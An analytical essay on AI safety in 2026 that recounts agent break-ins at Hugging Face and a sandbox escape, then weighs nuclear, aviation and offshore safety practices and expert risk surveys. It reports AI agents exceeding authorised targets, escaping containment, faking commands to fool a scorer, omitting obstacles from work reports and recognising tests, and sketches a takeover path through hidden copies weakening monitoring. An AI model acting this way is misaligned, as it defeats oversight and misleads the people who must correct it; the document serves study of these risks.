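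After the *Challenger* accident, NASA redesigned the booster joints and set up a new safety office, and the shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. But the official investigation of the *Columbia* accident concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the *Challenger* accident. During *Columbia*'s flight, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, and managers didn't obtain them. The engineers had to prove that something was unsafe, as engineers had before *Challenger*'s launch.

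An organisation can therefore fix the part that failed without changing how it handles warnings. The repair may even make people more confident that they have solved the whole problem.

### How developers responded in 2026

Some calls for a slower pace came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hindustan Times recounts that in June Anthropic wrote that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development, and that OpenAI soon suggested a global body might eventually help do this. In July, employees followed with a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The incident therefore can't be the only reason for what followed.

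Some researchers at Anthropic took the break-in as proof that their company's approach was safer, until late July, when Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

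Both companies released new models in September. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. According to NDTV, the company admitted moments before the launch that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor the systems it was developing. Anthropic released two versions of another model that month, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

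OpenAI had also written a new test, based on the July incident, to measure whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model involved in the incident, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in products, and Astra never did. This shows that the company learned something specific from the incident. But OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model that passes it may still exceed its limits in other situations.

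### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one in July could be capable of taking over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that development should slow down. OpenAI also planned to delay its stock-market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

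Others disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said more powerful systems were essential for progress. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should set its own pace. President Trump said a slowdown would only help China, and that people were warning about "things that won't happen". Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to preserve American dominance.

According to Hindustan Times, some sceptics suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to postpone their listings. This is less plausible for Anthropic, which went ahead with its listing in November.

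Anthropic had become more careful in some ways, but it still released another model ten days after Amodei's essay. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as the company's first release since its call for pacing. Outside evaluators had tested it, and Anthropic had added impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents to its own tests.

### A second escape and a withheld model

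One of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models around 20 September. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

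In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised limits or telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product for a reason related to control, although those faults also make a model a worse product.

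The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes OpenAI's safety report on it. Before letting staff use the model more widely, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. But GPT-6.2 Astra omitted obstacles from reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and in early tests it was easier to persuade to break its rules. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. The new model may still have been better than the withheld one, but it too had a weakness in reporting honestly on its work.

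Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 eight days earlier, shortly after Google released its Gemini 4 models. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and another outside evaluator tested Anthropic's models before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

### What remained by the end of November

The training pauses had ended, and OpenAI had replaced the model it had withheld. Some of the changes remained, including the restrictions on internet access, the new monitoring and the use of outside testers. But the companies had no agreement on how fast to develop AI. Three companies whose leaders wanted a slowdown had released major new models within about ten weeks of Amodei's essay.

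The releases alone don't prove that development continued at full speed. Companies had probably trained some of these models, at least partly, before September, and nobody knows what they would have released otherwise. Monthly figures for the computing power they used in training would be better evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi cites METR's estimate that AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. He therefore disputes Anthropic's conclusion that its new model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for speeding up research. The estimate was for a newer internal model, though he considers the two models fairly close in ability.

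The developers corrected particular weaknesses, as NASA did with its booster joints. There is much less evidence that they changed the conditions that had made those weaknesses dangerous. Every company still had reason to fear that a rival would get ahead if it stopped for long, and the president had rejected a slowdown that might have applied to them all. It is also too early to tell whether the new safeguards will last, since NASA's failure to learn from *Challenger* became obvious only 17 years later.

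### Did the system work, or was this the last warning?

OpenAI's account of its 11-day pause supports the hopeful view that the system works, since the pauses came before any catastrophe. The company stopped work after a limited incident, searched for other weaknesses and repaired what it found. It said the search also provided evidence about its existing protections. It told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and held back a model it could have sold. OpenAI responded better in September than on 27 June, when staff let the test continue.

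However, the September escape came after the August pause, so the first round of repairs had missed a way out. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that doesn't rule out a route that was harder to exploit. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in its products, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

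Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July incident, is more pessimistic. Writing in a personal capacity in August, she called it a major warning shot that might be the last. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and she thought they could easily have tried to deceive human investigators instead. Future agents may be better at hiding what they did, and companies may cover up the problem without solving it.

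Cotra thought AI agents would probably be able, within six months, to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Her six-month estimate covered only this first step. The copies could then weaken the monitoring, influence the training of later models and gradually take over the company as it delegated more work to AI. She also wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known half a year earlier to a full AI takeover. This is an expert's impression after seeing unusually good evidence, but there is no way to measure that distance, and each later step could fail.

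The September escape shows that July's warning wasn't the last. But Cotra was mainly worried about what happens once agents try to hide from people, and an escape that OpenAI noticed can't show us that. If no similar incident becomes public in 2027, the repairs may have worked, or the agents may have become harder to catch. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so good behaviour in tests will be weaker evidence that the repairs worked. Outside investigators could help determine which explanation is right if they could search a company's records themselves.

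## Which safety practices from high-hazard industries work, and would they work for AI?

In nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, outsiders have examined companies' records and procedures for decades, usually because a disaster forced companies to let them in. AI developers have begun to copy some of these practices and promised to copy others. The evidence that these practices work is uneven, because governments and companies mostly introduced them across a whole industry at once, which left no comparison group.

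### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

Nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits each nuclear plant. The team watches the operators at work, compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere, and grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak openly, but it shows the grades to the chief executives of all the utilities.

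In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained why nuclear utilities accepted oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. After Three Mile Island, another meltdown anywhere in the country might have turned the public against every reactor, so each utility had a financial interest in improving the worst one. Utilities also served separate territories, so they gave up little competitive advantage by sharing what they knew. A bad grade from INPO could raise a plant's insurance premiums, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant whose owner ignored INPO.

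INPO needed that support at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where it had criticised management for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board blaming the company's management, and its two top executives soon left.

The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one a year by 1990. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Both organisations also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, after years of inspections, workers there found that acid had eaten through nearly all the steel at one spot in the reactor's lid.

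The closest AI equivalent is a planned standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. The founders hadn't decided whether it would test models itself.

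SAFA would have no regulator like the NRC to back it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly objected. Meta isn't expected to be among the first companies SAFA assesses, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

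One AI developer's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them, so each has some reason to care about the others' safety. They are also direct competitors, but this alone needn't ruin peer inspection. INPO continued its work after many reactors had to earn their income in the market, and the study described earlier found that safety at those reactors improved. However, power companies all sell the same electricity and have few technical secrets from one another. An AI developer's most valuable secret may be the training methods that a rival's inspector would need to see. Developers would find it easier to accept inspectors who work for none of them.

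### Investigators who can demand evidence

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and it can legally compel companies to hand over records. Experts from the airline and the manufacturer help because they know the aircraft, but the NTSB directs them and keeps lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. People who sue for damages can't use its conclusion about the cause as evidence, which makes it less risky for companies to cooperate.

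The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't make rules or punish anyone. It publishes recommendations, and recipients adopt more than four in five, though sometimes slowly. After a fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747 in 1996, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration to reduce flammable vapour in tanks, but the agency didn't issue a rule requiring this until 2008. Flying has become far safer since the NTSB began its work, but better engines, navigation and training contributed too.

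METR proposed something similar for AI in July 2026. It wants developers to log incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, the investigators should establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people, and whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, and they might have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

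That summer, METR and Redwood Research carried out a much smaller version at OpenAI's invitation, but they couldn't run the main model. In Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The article called for a regulator that could force developers to turn over evidence. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a US senator asked OpenAI several questions, including whether it had restricted what the investigators could see, but a letter doesn't compel an answer as a subpoena does.

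AI therefore has investigations by invitation but no standing investigator with legal powers. Outside evaluators also work by invitation. METR's list of its work, which runs to 5 November, includes a three-week attempt by a METR employee to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, a similar exercise at OpenAI published in October, and reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports. It includes no permanent placement of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, although other evaluators may have begun one.

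### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and their airliner hit a hill in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected such warnings since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it because pilots didn't trust the FAA, which could punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names and warn the industry about serious hazards. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine or suspend them for it, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

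People have submitted around two million reports, many about problems that no accident investigation would have found. The number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. No one has run a comparison that could show how many crashes the system prevented. However, the system is cheap enough that one useful warning, received in time, would justify its cost.

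AI seems to have no equivalent of aviation's reporting system, in which the person who saw a problem decides whether it counts. California requires developers to report certain serious incidents, and OpenAI began a voluntary system in September 2026 with six cases, but under such a system the company decides what counts. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the oldest of these cases dated from October 2025, and that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki because it didn't count this as a security incident.

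A confidential reporting system for AI might have helped when the contractor mistakenly gave both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models internet access. An engineer who noticed the mistake at one company could have used the system to warn the other without naming anyone. AI staff probably fear losing their jobs more than being fined by a regulator, so the system would have to hide their identity from their employer. That would be hard if only four people knew about an incident.

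### Safety cases and the danger of paperwork

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases central to offshore safety after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump, and gas escaped and ignited. A government inspector had visited the platform a month earlier and found little wrong.

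Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that inspectors with checklists couldn't find such dangers. He recommended that every operator work out how its own platform could kill people and show that it had reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Since the 1990s, the regulator has had to accept a British platform's safety case before the platform can operate. Larger leaks of oil and gas have become much less common since then, but again there is no comparison group. Nancy Leveson, who developed STAMP, argued in 2011 that there was little evidence for safety cases in general. She also warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find support for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it.

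The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fuel leaking onto a very hot pipe and prevented the accident. But everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short enough for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to use.

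*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write such arguments too, and acknowledged that the method was at an early stage. OpenAI took up the idea after the summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework.

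A safety case for such a run might claim that no agent will damage outside systems. To support this, the developer would have to show that agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if they did, and that staff would stop the run in time. The events of July would have refuted all three claims. Agents reached the internet, OpenAI's staff misjudged the alarm of 27 June, and the test continued. Writing the argument down beforehand would at least have required the developer to ask who would answer an alarm and what they would do.

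OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against safety review becoming a paperwork exercise. They ask for written dissents before a training run starts. The head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Safety would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, whereas a British platform operator has to convince a regulator. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give a veto to the board and ordinary technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but that they still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

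OpenAI had described safety cases only as an aspiration, but by 18 November it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them. It also said it now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. So one company uses safety cases, by its own account, but no independent body signs them off.

### Random inspections

Of these practices, ordinary workplace inspections have the best evidence behind them. California's workplace safety agency chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which created something close to an experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected companies with 409 similar ones that the agency could have inspected but didn't. The inspected companies had 9.4%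 fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove companies out of business.

The inspectors looked for visible hazards such as unguarded machines, and injuries were common enough to count. The study provides little evidence about kinds of accident that may never have happened before. But it shows that an outsider's visit can change what a company does at modest cost, and it weakens the claim that companies would already have made every worthwhile improvement.

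An AI inspector could pick a day or a training run at random and ask to see the logs, the alarms and how staff responded to each alarm. Bodkin and colleagues' proposed audits, in which staff must explain randomly chosen research, are a version of this. No government carries out such inspections of frontier developers' internal work. Evaluators with permanent access could do so if their agreement lets them choose what to look at and publish what they find.

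### Liability and compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance can make liability work even when a company couldn't pay for the harm itself, because the insurer pays and will charge careless customers more. American petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into drinking water, must prove that they could pay for a clean-up. Michigan used to cover them through a state fund that charged good and bad stations alike. When the state ended this cover, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old, risky tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White reported in 2011 that leaks fell by more than 20% after the change.

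Nuclear operators must also buy about $500 million of insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all the country's operators have to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives them one more reason to care about one another's safety. But the law caps what they owe, because insurers in the 1950s wouldn't cover a worst case they couldn't estimate.

No government seems to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophe. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that they should have to carry liability insurance, and that courts should award extra damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. Developers would then pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, because afterwards there might be no court able to make them pay. The break-in at Hugging Face might be such a case, but judges would have to decide how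 close it came to something worse, and the experts who studied it disagree about that.

### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

In October 2026, David Robinson argued for these practices in an essay for *The Atlantic*, which thezvi quotes at length. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely" or running reactors. He wanted developers to hire such people and to work with layers of backup and slow, careful planning.

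Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models and learning from the problems that appear. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes, but learning from failure becomes a mistake when a single failure could be too large to recover from. Robinson feared that more capable models could cause such a failure.

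Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices which had been adequate a year earlier no longer were. Miles Brundage, a former colleague, agreed with Robinson and regretted helping to popularise the term "iterative deployment" because it had given people an excuse to be sloppy. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but shouldn't release models with flaws they already know about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, saying that iterative deployment had been a great success and that if it was now too dangerous to continue, the company had learned this by doing it.

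thezvi objected from the other side. He thought Robinson was asking for what developers had needed six months earlier, and that ordinary safety engineering wouldn't be enough for AI much smarter than people. The two are closer than this suggests, because Robinson also said that nobody yet knows how to make models reliably choose safe behaviour, and that this requires new science. His complaint about staff is easier to act on. Someone from a nuclear plant wouldn't know how to align a model, but might have questioned the decision of 27 June to let the test continue.

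### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Engineers have decades of records on how often a valve or an engine fails. AI developers can measure failures in tests, and sometimes find many. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. Suppose a developer wanted to be 95% confident that a model tries to disable its monitor in fewer than one run in 10,000. It would need n independent runs without an attempt, where

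0.9999ⁿ = 0.05,

so n is about 30,000. A large developer could afford that many. But the result would apply only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real work, and a model that recognises tests may not. The developer would also have to start again with each new model, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

There is no agreed measure of how capable a model is. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability limit. It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

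The science of the hazard is also weak. Barrett and colleagues prefer Leveson's method to older kinds of hazard analysis because AI systems learn and change, but they say nobody can yet have evidence that it would work for far more advanced systems. Unlike a reactor, an AI agent may conceal what it did from an inspector. AI can also do harm before release, whereas an aircraft endangers the public only once it flies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the main model was released.

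Confidential reporting is the practice least affected by these differences. It doesn't require failure rates or a theory of the hazard, it works as well before a model is released as after, and a warning can reach other companies within days. But staff can only report what they notice, so reporting would become less useful if AI agents learned to hide their actions.

Random inspection would also work for AI, provided inspectors can see internal work. It may suit AI better than planned tests, because a model is less likely to detect an inspection of its everyday tasks.

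Independent investigation works for AI only if the evidence is trustworthy. Aircraft carry recorders that survive a crash, and AI developers need records that agents can't alter. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can change them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Speed also matters. NTSB investigations often take more than a year, and by then a developer would have replaced the model several times, though perhaps not the training methods that caused the problem. METR suggests a narrower first investigation, which would get the basic facts out sooner.

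Peer inspection could work for AI with two changes. Inspectors would have to be on site permanently, because a visit every two years would miss whole generations of models. They would also need a regulator's backing, as INPO, the US nuclear industry's peer inspection body, had at the Peach Bottom plant, because AI developers have stronger reasons than utilities to ignore one another's advice.

Safety cases transfer least well to AI when they are used to prove that a model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case's argument has to be defensible, and nobody can yet defend one for a model that may behave differently when unobserved. Safety cases are more promising as arguments about containment, since people can test whether an agent can get out and whether staff respond to an alarm. OpenAI's guidelines apply at an earlier stage, reinforcement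 learning, and do not cover internal or public use. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed even though the people who wrote it understood aircraft well, so a developer's safety case for a new kind of AI needs a reviewer who is free to reject it.

Insurance depends most on known failure rates and on harm that someone can pay for. It could make developers more careful with agents that delete databases or break into other companies' systems, and insurers might demand better records. But an insurer could not calculate a premium for loss of control, or pay the claim if it happened.

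## How likely do experts think these routes are, and what do sceptics say?

There are no past cases of loss of control from which to calculate its probability, so any estimate is a judgement, even if it comes from a careful survey.

### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The researchers emailed people from a database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached others through professional networks and let people volunteer. Of the 826 people they invited by email or on a colleague's suggestion, 163 took part.

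They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts gave their ratings and reasons in September 2025, and could revise them in October and November after reading what the others had written. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings. In all, 214 experts finished all three rounds.

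Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. An expert might give 50 points to "substantial" harm, 35 to "severe" and 15 to "catastrophic". Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The experts gave competitive dynamics an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before. This category covered both companies and states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14–17% for competition and governance failure, which implies about 14% for governance failure, where rules and oversight don't keep up with AI.

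The experts also gave estimates for a future in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimate for competition fell by about ten points to 7%, and the one for governance failure fell to between 5% and 10%. The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell by as much as the one for competition, but from a higher start of 21.5%, so the experts may think competition is relatively easy to reduce. One expert suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it, but was less sure what would work between countries. However, the survey didn't say what the efforts would be, so some experts may have imagined an agreement to slow down, and others a voluntary code.

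The list did not include loss of control. The closest items were AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, rated at about 17% without new efforts and 9% with them, and people losing their autonomy by delegating decisions. The ratings for competition and governance failure don't measure loss of control either, because they also cover catastrophes in which people keep control of the AI. For example, a faulty AI system that cost banks $150 billion would count even if engineers switched it off the same afternoon.

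### What the percentages mean

The 16.6% is an average of experts' beliefs, not a frequency counted from past events, such as one engine failure in every 100,000 flights. Every expert could have said about 17%, or one in six could have been certain of catastrophe while the rest gave it no chance. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes. Waiting until 2030 won't settle who was right, because a 16.6% chance is compatible with a single five-year period that includes a catastrophe or one that doesn't.

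The ratings also can't be added up. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or 85%. But many of the items describe parts of the same story. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment, which other items covered. If all the risks came from one shared cause, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single rating. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for an overall figure and warn readers not to infer one.

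There are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. Worried people are more likely to volunteer for a survey about AI risk, and people who specialise in races between developers probably thought those races were dangerous before they took up the subject. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. However, one tournament defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, so much of the gap between the tournament and survey estimates may come from the definition.

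Even if the experts overestimated the danger from competition tenfold, the risk would still be about 1.7% over five years, which few industries would accept for an event that could kill a million people. The survey is a reasonable basis for taking competition and weak regulation seriously, but a poor guide to how likely either is to end in loss of control. It also ended before most of the events of 2026, so the experts couldn't consider Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause or the break-in at Hugging Face.

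### A review of the laboratory evidence

Another approach is to assess the quality of the evidence rather than estimate a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as deception, persuasion and resistance to being shut down. Three of them separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory, with disagreements settled by majority.

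They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations. The rating doesn't measure how likely the danger is. No study got the top grade for applying outside the laboratory. In many of the deception studies, for instance, researchers had strongly steered the model towards deceiving someone. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, so one would expect any bias to make the verdict less cautious.

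The same label can cover very different amounts of evidence. Seven assessments examined deception, of which four supported it, one went against it and two were too flawed to count for much. Goal misgeneralisation, the fault in the coin-collecting agent, got the same label based on a single study that may not have shown it at all. The only two studies on whether AI systems can copy themselves without help disagreed, and Uuk and colleagues called the evidence "speculative".

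The review rated the eighth property, situational awareness, "weakly implausible". A model with this property knows facts about itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise tests. The review covers only models up to mid-2025, and it requires more than recognising a test, because a model might recognise a published test simply from having seen it in training. That distinction matters less to a company relying on the test than to a scientist studying self-knowledge, since a model that remembers the questions may still behave differently when it sees them.

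The review doesn't cover organisational causes, and none of the eight properties concerns a company's deadlines, board or regulator. It considers only systems that might actively seek power, leaves out the gradual handover of decisions to AI, and mostly sets aside whether safeguards would stop a dangerous system. The findings therefore help in judging whether a system could escape, but they are hardly any help in judging whether people would give it the opportunity.

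The break-in at Hugging Face provides some of the missing evidence from outside the laboratory, but it happened during a test with safeguards switched off, so it can't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

### What experts disagree about

Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement over loss of control to differing views on what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and prevent it.

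Only the disagreement about deployment is directly about organisations, but the argument that monitoring will prevent disaster also depends on them, because it assumes that people will act on what monitoring finds. OpenAI's staff received an alarm before the break-in and let the test continue.

Each kind of disagreement calls for different evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one step towards catastrophe isn't automatically evidence for the others. For example, studies of accidents and markets can show that companies neglect warnings, but not that a future model will be able to exploit that neglect.

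### Estimates from inside the companies

People at frontier developers sometimes give their own probabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. He could have meant loss of control, misuse, mass unemployment or several of these, so his figure can't be compared with the survey's.

Estimates from insiders at AI companies deserve separate treatment because insiders see unreleased models and know how their colleagues respond to warnings. But the likelihood of catastrophe also depends on what governments and rival companies will do, and engineers may be no better than anyone else at predicting that.

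Selection could bias the estimates either way. People who think the work is too dangerous may never apply for these jobs or may resign, which removes high estimates. Those who stay own valuable shares and may find it uncomfortable to believe that their work could end in disaster. But companies' safety teams attract people who were already worried, and journalists are more likely to report frightening numbers. Executives may also gain from describing their product as extremely powerful.

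Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. A better survey would ask a random sample of each company's staff, anonymously, about a precisely defined event. The Delphi study can't replace such a survey, because only nine of the 227 experts who described their employer worked at a frontier developer, and Saeri and colleagues report the answers only in aggregate.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

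The best-known sceptical argument comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which transformed society without becoming an independent actor that people had to defeat. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treats the fundamental question behind the wider argument as whether AI is "normal" in this sense.

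Their case begins with the difference between inventing something and using it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the spread of those products. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product that uses them. People first use the editor to make simple apps, and only later change how they work. After interviewing Narayanan, the publisher Tim O'Reilly summarised the idea by saying that the pace of adoption determines how fast society changes. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around them, which took decades.

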